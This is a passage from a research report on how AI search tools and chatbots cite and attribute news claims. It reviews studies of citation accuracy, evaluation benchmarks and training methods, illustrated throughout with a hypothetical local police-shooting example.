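The model then drafts the answer. In a common design, each passage has a number, and the model writes that number after any sentence it bases on the passage. Other software turns the numbers into links. A wrong number produces a link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. Some systems write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, so they can cite a page that wasn't used to write the answer. A model that generates a web address itself can produce one that looks right but doesn't exist.

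None of these steps requires the software to find out who first made a claim.

### Wrong articles and republished copies

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

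That March, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that the AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the queries. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

Some links led to republished copies. Perplexity's paid version cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it, but ChatGPT still cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. So a newspaper's stories may still appear in a chatbot's answers after the newspaper blocks its crawler, but with another site credited.

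A syndicated copy usually names the paper it came from, so citing one is less harmful than citing a dead link. But the citation under the chatbot's answer names the outlet that republished the article. If the chatbot also cites the original, the reader sees two outlets' names for one article.

Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. The error rates also describe early 2025, and the tools have changed a great deal since. More importantly for this report, the test would have counted the newspaper as the original source even if an excerpt had come word for word from a press release.

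Companies' own articles circulate as reprints too. In August 2026, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 ran *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* on its website. Matt Dzugan wrote it "for Muck Rack", a company that sells software to public relations teams. The byline shows this, but a chatbot that linked to this copy might show only the station's name. Muck Rack and its competitors publish many counts of which sites chatbots cite. Their customers want to know how to get into AI answers, so these counts are better treated as leads to check than as evidence.

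### Outlets credited with other people's claims

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, then graded the answers, which were in 14 languages. The main results cover 2,709 answers.

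Thirty-one percent of the answers had serious sourcing faults, including links that didn't support the claim, missing sources, and attributions that nobody could verify.

| Assistant | Serious sourcing fault | Serious fault of any kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total, and the rate for the other three together is 18 percent. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini credited an outlet but linked to a different one or to none. The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied by mentioning the broadcaster without using its pages.

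Long lists of links did not guarantee quality. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such links "ceremonial citations".

Chatbots sometimes attribute a claim to a news outlet when someone else made it. Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, with the finding that climate change had raised the risk of fire around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, but the criticism came from other people.

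The equivalent in Eastmere would be "According to the Courier, the man reached for a weapon". That sentence presents a police claim as the newspaper's own finding, but it would pass a quick check because it has an attribution and may have a working link.

Other answers omitted the speaker entirely. One Copilot answer described Donald Trump's tariffs as equivalent to those of America's trading partners. A Radio-Canada journalist pointed out that this was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. Copilot also presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO in an interview as fact.

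The journalists found serious confusion between opinion and fact in 6 percent of the answers. This is the study's closest measure of attribution loss, though it may miss many cases. "The man reached for a weapon" isn't an opinion, so a grader looking for opinions could easily overlook a missing "police said".

The broadcasters' own journalists graded the answers, and the broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want AI companies to display prominent links to their work. They did report an improvement in the BBC's share of the tests, where answers with a serious fault of any kind fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second. The companies have released several new models since then, so the 2025 figures may be too high for current ones. The EBU was still using them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks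 that protect public service media* (2026).

### Police and council pages in local answers

In *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, Waugh (2026) reports a more recent study of how often AI tools bypass newspapers. Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's two AI search features 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. The subjects included crime, planning, housing, roads, sport and council decisions. The study used 30,000 prompts in total, so Searchable presumably put each question to each tool three times.

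ChatGPT cited councils or government bodies for 81.3 percent of questions and local news for 0.9 percent. For questions about crime, police websites appeared in 95.9 percent of the answers and apparently accounted for 57.8 percent of the links.

Waugh also puts ChatGPT's citations of local papers at 21.2 percent and of national papers at 18.8 percent. These figures can't have the same base as the 0.9 percent, and are probably shares of the news sources alone.

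Only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources, in 18th place. National papers have an advantage in this ranking because they can turn up in answers about all 100 towns, while a paper that covers one town can turn up only in answers about that town.

Searchable has a commercial reason to publicise these results, since a newspaper that learns it is missing from AI answers is a potential customer. But independent US figures show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that government sites made up 6 percent of the links in Google's AI summaries and 2 percent of those in its ordinary results, while news sites made up 5 percent of both. Pew looked at searches of every kind, so many of the government pages probably concerned subjects such as taxes or health.

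An official page is often the right source to use. A council is the best source for its own planning decisions, and a newspaper's report of one may be out of date. Models also tended to favour government sources in the tests with conflicting tables, which may partly explain ChatGPT's choices. Council pages are also free to read and rarely block access, which could be another reason.

Nor does citing an official page amount to source laundering. A link to the Eastmere police site reveals more about where the account came from than a link to the Courier's reprint does. How much the reader learns depends on the wording and the link together:

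| Wording of the answer | Link to the police site | Link to the Courier's reprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Police said he reached for a weapon" | Both the text and the link show the source | The text shows the source |
| "He reached for a weapon" | Only the link shows the source | The reader can't see the source |

Searchable's figures cover ChatGPT's links but not its wording, so they can't show how often it presented an official claim as plain fact. They do suggest that, for local crime, the case in the bottom right cell of the table may be less common than the case to its left.

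An answer can credit an official source and still be one-sided. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's journalist noted that these pages left out the two constitutional changes that had worked in Putin's favour. Answers can also repeat a source's promotional language. When asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot relied entirely on FIFA, football's governing body, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football".

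The same would happen in Eastmere if a chatbot used only the police site. The reader would know the account came from the police, but wouldn't learn that a shopkeeper had told the Herald something different.

### Government articles and partisan sites among the news

Search engines sometimes class a government page as news. In August 2025, after Trump had sent National Guard troops to Washington, two journalism researchers asked Google whether the city was safe. The first result under the "news" tab was an article by the US Department of Defense, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The White House Is Its Own Media Outlet* (2025). The department's article looked like a news report, with a photo of a smiling family and a quote from an Air Force sergeant, but didn't mention that crime in the city had fallen over the previous two years. A Google News search for "Smithsonian" put a White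 House article above pieces from the New York Times and The Atlantic.

Google replied that Google News had included press releases and articles from government sites for years, and that this had not changed recently. The researchers found that White House articles appeared more often in a dataset of Google News results after Trump's second inauguration, and attributed the increase to the administration's media strategy.

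Google News shows readers the name of the site beside each result. A chatbot that treated the "news" category as a sign of independent reporting could leave out the site's name and describe the Defense Department's article as news coverage. The researchers didn't test whether any chatbot does this.

Partisan sites that look like local newspapers are harder to recognise because their names don't show who owns them. In Alaska, local reporters traced The Alaska Independent to a company called American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A chatbot that cites The Alaska Navigator names the page correctly but doesn't show readers its link to One Nation.

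NewsGuard, the ratings company, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan news sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) relays the results, which date from September 2026. Of 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one of the sites, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

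The rate for individual chatbots ranged from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT. Each chatbot gave only about 24 answers, so small differences between them mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period.

NewsGuard seems to have chosen its questions with these 12 sites in mind, so chatbots probably cite partisan sites less often when people ask about elections in general. NewsGuard also gains when people worry about unlabelled sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The lack of labels is the more solid finding because it doesn't depend on how often the sites came up. Of the 81 answers that cited one of them, 80 gave no warning.

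### How often readers open the links

Readers could often find a missing "police said" by opening the cited page, but they rarely open it. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1 percent of visits. The true rate may be slightly higher, because Pew collected at most three links per summary and did so by rerunning the searches in April.

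People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to those without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, since Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions.

People say they click much more than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 percent of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

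These figures don't strictly contradict Pew's, because Pew counted visits and the surveys counted people. Somebody who opens links only for important stories might honestly answer "often". People also misremember their habits and may want to appear more careful than they are. When surveys and browsing records differ this much, the records are the better guide, although they cover Google's summaries and not chatbots.

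Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent the year before. Across 27 countries, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to a news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. Most of that gap exists because far fewer people use chatbots for news than use search engines.

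Chatbot users who did click were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. That habit should help when something in an answer seems doubtful, but readers have little reason to doubt "He reached for a weapon" when the names of three newspapers follow it.

### Britain's rule on attribution in Google's AI answers

The United Kingdom has begun to regulate how Google credits the pages behind its AI answers. On 3 June 2026 the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a conduct requirement on Google search. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. When an AI result uses a publisher's material, Google must clearly attribute it and include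 an easy-to-spot link, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to explain how it selects content for attribution, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can report a wrong or missing credit, and to supply figures on impressions and clicks for AI features. Those figures could show how often British readers open the links, which would be far better evidence than surveys.

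The rule protects the site whose page Google used, even if the claim came from someone else. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines "publisher" as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the Eastmere police would be the publisher of their own release. But if Google used the Courier's reprint, a clear link to the Courier would apparently satisfy the rule, even if the answer never mentioned the police.

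A second requirement followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. Both requirements apply only to Google, so neither covers ChatGPT's answers about British towns.

The right to opt out of AI answers could make official statements more prominent in them. A local paper that opts out withdraws its reporters' own findings, while a police force has good reason to leave its pages in. It is too early to know whether many papers will opt out. Google told the CMA that it would need the full nine-month implementation period to let publishers opt out page by page, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. With that control, the Herald could withhold its interview with the shopkeeper and leave the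 reprinted police account available to Google.

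## How faithful attribution is measured

Researchers can test four things about a citation: whether the linked page supports the sentence, whether the model used that page, whether the sentence still names the speaker, and whether the claim originated on that page. An answer can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Suppose a chatbot describes the Eastmere shooting in five sentences. All five claims come from the police release, which the news agency turned into an article that all three papers printed. The Herald ran the article whole, with "police said" throughout. The Courier and the Echo cut those words and the last paragraph, which was about the man's condition.

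| Sentence in the answer | Link | What the linked page prints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police said an officer shot and wounded a man on Tuesday. | Herald | The same |
| The man had reached for a weapon. | Courier | The same |
| He had ignored two warnings. | Courier | The same |
| The officer fired once. | Echo | The same |
| Police said the man was in a stable condition. | Courier | Nothing about his condition |

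### Whether the linked page supports the sentence

Many citation tests build on a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence is attributable if the page or passage offered as its source supports it, meaning that an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to [source], [sentence]".

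Raters first read a sentence without its source and decide whether they understand it. They judge its meaning in context. After a question about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Raters then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the sentence. Five raters judged each example, and pairs of raters agreed about support 88 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

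Text that closely follows its source is more likely to meet the standard. Summaries that copied sentences from news articles passed 99.4 percent of the time. Only 54.1 percent of the highlights that journalists wrote for the same kind of article passed, probably because the journalists added facts from elsewhere.

Raters must ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate check. In one of their training examples, a news article said that a prisoner had carved "666" into his forehead. It credited Omaha.com with reporting that he had told his attorney about it by phone. Under the guidelines, a summary that mentions neither the website nor the call is fully supported, because the article also stated the event as fact. The sentence "According to the Courier, the man had reached for a weapon" passes for the same reason.

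Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check. Their benchmark, ALCE, replaces the human rater with an entailment model, which reads two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. Write φ(p, s) = 1 if the model decides that sentence s follows from passage p, and 0 if not. ALCE then calculates two scores:

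- Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one link and for which φ(all linked passages together, s) = 1.
- Citation precision is the share of links that do some work. A link fails if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also fails if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other linked passages support it without that passage.

In the Eastmere answer, the links support four of the five sentences, so recall is 4/5, or 0.8. Each sentence has one link and four of the five links count, so precision is also 0.8. Linking to extra reprints would not lower either score. If the chatbot had linked both the Courier and the Echo under the sentence about the weapon, both links would count because each page supports the sentence on its own.

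In 2023, ChatGPT scored 73.6 percent for recall and 72.5 percent for precision on ALCE's factual questions about Wikipedia topics. On questions from a Reddit forum, even the best systems left about half of their answers without full support. Those models are long out of date, but *FineRef* (2026) still reports scores on the benchmark, using an entailment model of the same type and size.

### Recent scores for support

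Newer benchmarks test systems that search the web and write long reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models. For the strongest ones, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page, but only 39 to 77 percent of the cited claims were accurate according to that page. A reader who finds the right topic on the linked page could easily assume the claim is there too. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites work by Onweller and colleagues in which accuracy fell further as agents made more tool calls, such as searches.

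Walters, Chen and Toni report much lower error rates in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026). They asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. When every model received the same search results, between 1.0 and 9.4 percent of answers cited a page that contradicted them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, and its rate was 2.6 percent when it used its own web search.

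The two studies don't conflict. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as bad only if the cited page contradicted the answer, and most of their questions had one short answer. A long report contains many claims that a cited page might support only partly or not mention.

The records of what the models read may matter more for news. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its own search, it opened no page in 53.6 percent of cases and answered from the short extracts in the search results, which can easily leave out attributions such as "police said". Across all the models in the controlled test, answers based only on extracts had contradicting citations 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent when the model opened a page and cited it.

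### Whether the model used the page

A cited page can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can say so and then link to a retrieved page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The paper calls a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the page also helped lead the model to write it.

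The difference matters when the linked page is better than the real source. Suppose a model learned the police account from reprints in its training data, then linked to a later Herald investigation that reached the same conclusion. The reader would think the answer came from the Herald when it came from the police.

An answer alone doesn't show which document caused the model to write it, so researchers change the documents and compare the answers. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built to answer questions from supplied documents, and added them to other documents. They then repeated the questions. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was a random one, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

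Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a flaw in that last condition. A model that has already cited a document will probably cite it again, with or without an added phrase. When they repeated the test on a smaller model, it cited such documents somewhere in the answer 79 to 90 percent of the time with the phrase added and 100 percent without it. The 55 percent figure therefore can't be accepted as it stands.

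The result for relevant but uncited documents was more robust, though the effect was smaller. The smaller model switched its citation to the doctored document in 2.9 to 14.8 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not whether the answer came from the model's memory.

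Altering a fact in the retrieved passages is a more direct way to test whether a model is answering from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value must have used the passages, while one that gave the original value had relied on its training. In Eastmere, a tester could change "Tuesday" to "Friday" in all three reprints and see which day the chatbot gives.

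Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters answered from memory in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the cases that the test could decide. In the four largest, 89 to 100 percent of these answers still carried a citation. How often a model answers from memory depends on how implausible the false date in the source is. One model ignored 4.6 percent of false dates that were off by two to five years and 16.3 percent of those off by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false date, added the real one and objected that the source seemed wrong, which is arguably the best possible answer.

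A third method removes one document at a time and runs the question again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score each document's influence as

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of links)

Each change is scored from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The method takes a lot of computation, because ten documents require eleven runs per question, and Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for their full set of 7,405 questions.

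Reprints cause a more basic problem. If a tester removes the Courier from the Eastmere documents, the chatbot can write the same five sentences from the Herald and the Echo. The words don't change, and two of the three linked papers remain, so the Courier's influence score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07. The Echo could score just as low, although four of the five sentences rest on text that all three papers share. To measure the influence of that text, the tester would have to know that the papers are copies and remove all three together.

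Removing or altering one newspaper's article works better for the sentence about the man's condition, because only the Herald printed that paragraph. If changing "stable" to "critical" in the Herald's article changes the answer, the model used the Herald and linked to the wrong newspaper.

### Whether the sentence keeps the speaker

A test of attribution loss has to identify who said what in the source text, then check whether the model's answer keeps those attributions. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do the first step. Student volunteers and the lead author marked 557 sourced statements in 34 articles from outlets ranging from local news sites to Reuters. Six models then had to find the statements and describe their sources.

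| What the model had to identify | Best score | Best model or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sourced statement | 76.6% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| The type of source | 88.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| The source's name | About 80% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B |
| The source's title | About 80% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B |
| The justification | About 35% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

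The five types of source were named people, named organisations, documents, anonymous sources and unnamed groups. The justification is the article's explanation of why a source is in the story, such as that the source witnessed an event. In Eastmere, it might be that the officer who fired belongs to the force that issued the account. Models did worst on the information that readers use to judge how much weight to give a source.

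The scores overstate how well the models did, because all but the first cover only statements that the model had found. Gemini found 76.6 percent of the statements and named the source correctly in about 80 percent of those, or roughly 61 percent of all statements. The first score also has no penalty for false alarms, so a model that marked every sentence as sourced would do well on it. In early trials, models often credited a claim in a leaked document to the person named in the document, when the journalist's source was the person who had leaked it. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

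Software that labels sources in this way could compare an article with its summary. Park and colleagues used model judges to make that comparison directly and found claims stripped of their speakers in 44.9 percent of summaries. But any such test needs the right text for comparison. Compared with the agency's article, the Eastmere answer keeps the attribution to police in two sentences and drops it in three. Compared with the linked pages, it drops none, because the Courier and the Echo had already cut "police said".

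Intelligence analysts need this kind of test because they can't report anything without knowing where it came from. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that matches each sentence of a summary to passages in the source documents. Analysts then judged whether the passages supported the sentence. Matching by embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's content, gave better results than matching with an entailment model.

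The researchers also compared summaries GPT-3.5 wrote directly from the documents with its paraphrases of key sentences that other software had selected. Analysts found full support more often for the paraphrases, in at least 74 percent of sentences for news and cybersecurity reports and 58.9 percent for disaster reports. But the task was easier for the paraphrases. In the news test, the selected text typically had about five sentences, and the analysts saw three of them as possible support.

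This work dates from 2023. A rating of full support doesn't establish that the summary still names the original speaker. An analyst who compares the summary's sentence "The man had reached for a weapon" with the identical sentence in the Courier would have to mark it as fully supported. The software has found where the summary got the sentence, but the analyst still doesn't know who made the claim.

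### Whether the claim began on the linked page

None of the benchmarks above checks whether the linked page is the original source of a claim or repeats it from elsewhere. The Tow Center's test of AI search came close to checking this, but it always counted the newspaper as the original source.

Copy detectors could supply part of such a test. They can group the three Eastmere papers into one chain, but the earliest page in a chain may not be the original. If the police emailed their release to the agency and never put it online, the first page a search engine can find is a copy. A fair test would therefore ask chatbots about releases whose reprints researchers have already traced, and check whether each answer names the organisation that wrote the release.

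The Eastmere answer would score zero on linking to the original source. Its five links go to three newspapers, whose reports were all based on one police release.

| Test | Sentences that pass |
| --- | --- |
| The linked page supports the sentence | 4 of 5 |
| The sentence keeps the speaker | 2 of 5 |
| The linked page is where the claim began | 0 of 5 |

A developer who measures only citation recall gets a score of 0.8 and looks for the sentence that failed. It is "Police said the man was in a stable condition", one of the two sentences that name the police. Linking it to the Herald raises both recall and precision to 1. But the answer still states the police account of the weapon, the warnings and the shot as fact, and every link still leads to a reprint of the same release.

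### How reliable the automatic judges are

Most large tests now use a model to judge citations, because human raters are slow. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task scored only about 80 percent on a benchmark of support judgements, and most of its errors involved nuances. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight newer judges on deliberately difficult citations. Their F1 scores for deciding whether a page supported a claim ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. The differences between the judges were within the margin of error.

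Model judges also differ in which mistakes they make. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model set-ups on legal citations. The set-ups caught between 51.5 and 82.7 percent of the hard-to-spot bad citations and wrongly flagged between 5.4 and 52.0 percent of the good ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) let models search for the legal opinions. GPT-5 found more than 80 percent of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half.

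False alarms matter most when bad citations are rare. Suppose an answer engine produces 100 links, five of which are bad in a way that is hard to spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a detection rate of 82.7 percent and a false alarm rate of 11.9 percent, would catch about four of the five but also flag about 11 good links, for a total of about 15, three times the true number of bad links. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about five good links and about eight links in total, but it would miss nearly half of the bad ones. Walters and colleagues avoided this problem by letting a model approve citations but never reject them. A person confirmed every rejection that required judgement.

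Entailment models can miss even a plain contradiction. When Abbas and colleagues changed the dates in the retrieved passages, one model repeated the original date from memory in 35 answers, although none of the passages it cited contained that date. The entailment model gave these answers a higher average score than those that had used the passages (0.329 against 0.214). Across all six models, the entailment model did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory.

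For news, the most important question about a judge is whether it accepts "The man reached for a weapon" when the page reads "Police said the man reached for a weapon". Under ALCE's definition it shouldn't, because φ = 1 is supposed to mean that the passage alone is enough to show the sentence is true, and this passage establishes only what the police said. Rashkin and colleagues' rules also suggest rejecting the sentence, since a sentence fails if it leaves out important context. But an entailment model may accept it anyway because nearly all the words match.

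Some newer instructions for judges are looser still. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a link counts as relevant if the page supports "some key points" of the statement, so a judge could reasonably decide that the police quotation is enough. The average scores above don't show how judges handle this case, because they combine many kinds of error. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving a judge the same claim after "police said", "police confirmed" and "police denied", and counting how often it accepts the bare claim. If a judge accepts the claim even after "police denied", it is only matching words.

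Whether a judge accepts claims without their attribution could greatly change a score. Suppose the Courier and the Echo had kept "police said", and the chatbot had dropped it from the same three sentences. A judge that accepts the bare claims would still give the chatbot's answer a recall of 0.8. A strict judge would reject all three, as well as the sentence with the wrong link, and recall would fall to 0.2. If the two papers then cut "police said" from their pages, the strict judge's score would return to 0.8 even though the chatbot's answer had not changed.

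## Training and system design that keep the source attached

Some researchers give every training document a name and train the model to recall it, so that a chatbot could cite its source for the claim that the man in Eastmere reached for a weapon. Others reward a model for linking to the right passage, or use software that records where each claim appears in the source and builds a summary from those claims. Publishers can also attach a signed label to the text before any model processes it.

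### Names for training documents

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model in two stages. The first stage used documents that each contained their own short identifying code. The second used questions with answers that ended with the code of the document containing the fact.

The test used 100,000 invented documents, each mixing facts about two to four fictitious people. Each document's code joined the first three letters of the surnames of the people in it, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The practice questions covered half of the documents, and the researchers tested the model on the other half.

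The model's ability to name the right document depended heavily on where the code appeared. When the code appeared once, at the start or the end, the model mostly failed, probably because it had tied the code to the document as a whole and not to each fact. When the code followed every sentence, the model (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters) answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly, and for those questions its first choice of document was right 47.3 percent of the time. But the repeated codes added about 80 percent to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary writing. Putting one code at the end did much less damage if the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the code, though this made every answer longer.

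Keeping the source attached is harder with real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages from Common Crawl, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, and identified each one by its title. Appending the title to each document barely worked. Training on practice material written by other models worked better. Some of this material named a document and asked about its contents, and some combined facts from several documents and named the source of each. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a model with 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-4.1 without this training.

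| Questions about | Title appended | Title plus practice material | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| New fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

The gains are large, but about two thirds or more of the citations were still wrong. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also uneven, because software restricted the small model to real titles but couldn't do the same for GPT-4.1. The method also requires a lot of training, since the practice material was seven times as long as the original documents.

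Repeating the documents more often was not enough to teach the model to cite them. In a test on the fictional documents, extra repetition raised the share that the model could name when given their full text from 27.0 to 74.6 percent, but its success rate at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. A model can apparently memorise a document's name without learning when to use it.

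Citations from memory may be most useful as a backup. In Huang and colleagues' tests, they were better than citations from search when the search results were poor, and worse when the results were good. Systems that combined the two generally did best.

Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicate documents so that each had one stable title. For news, that would stop a chatbot from citing the Eastmere account three times, but the remaining title would probably be a newspaper headline rather than that of the official statement. Khalifa and colleagues let each fact appear in only one document, so their result doesn't show which source a model would name for a fact that three newspapers printed.

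An easier step is to keep the web address at the start of each training document. Developers have a reason to do this apart from citation, because it can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average test score of one trained without addresses on 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers a preliminary hypothesis that the model learns to give more weight to useful sources. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such metadata with news text, and proposes also labeling text by type of source, such as books and web pages.

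None of this teaches a model to cite its sources, and the Courier's web address still identifies the Courier rather than the police. A developer could label all three reprints "statement by Eastmere police", but somebody would first have to trace them to the police release.

A model might learn to do that tracing. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to search the literature for the work cited in a passage from a scientific paper. They collected 7,607 examples from computer science. News offers fewer ready-made examples because newspapers rarely cite a release. The Dutch researchers showed one way to produce them when they collected releases from organisations and matched them to articles.

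### Quoting a page and correcting an answer

Two systems from 2022 established much of the approach that later work refined. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. When the model quoted, software restricted it to text that appeared on the page. Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences, and the researchers used its scores to train GopherCite further and to choose among its drafts.

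Raters found 80 percent of the system's answers to factual questions plausible and supported, and 67 percent of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90 and 80 percent.

One of GopherCite's failures is a small example of attribution loss. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings". It quoted a page that gave "it gives you wings" as the company's slogan, and the answer counted as supported even though it stated the slogan as fact. Across a set of misleading questions, raters judged 59.3 percent of answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative.

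Menick and colleagues point out that if no web page says Red Bull can't make wings grow, a true answer has no quotation to support it. Likewise, on the morning after the Eastmere shooting, there may be no page that disputes the police account. A quotation from a page that kept "police said" would at least show the reader who was speaking, provided the model included those words. The model could leave them out and still quote exactly, by taking only "the man reached for a weapon" from "Police said the man reached for a weapon".

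*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) corrects a model's answers after they are written, without changing the model. The system turns an answer into questions, searches Google for each one and picks the most relevant passage. If the passage implies a different reply to the question than the answer does, the system edits the answer. For factual answers by Google's PaLM model, editing raised the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported from 35.4 to 43.4 percent. The edits preserved the original intent of 90 percent of the answers.

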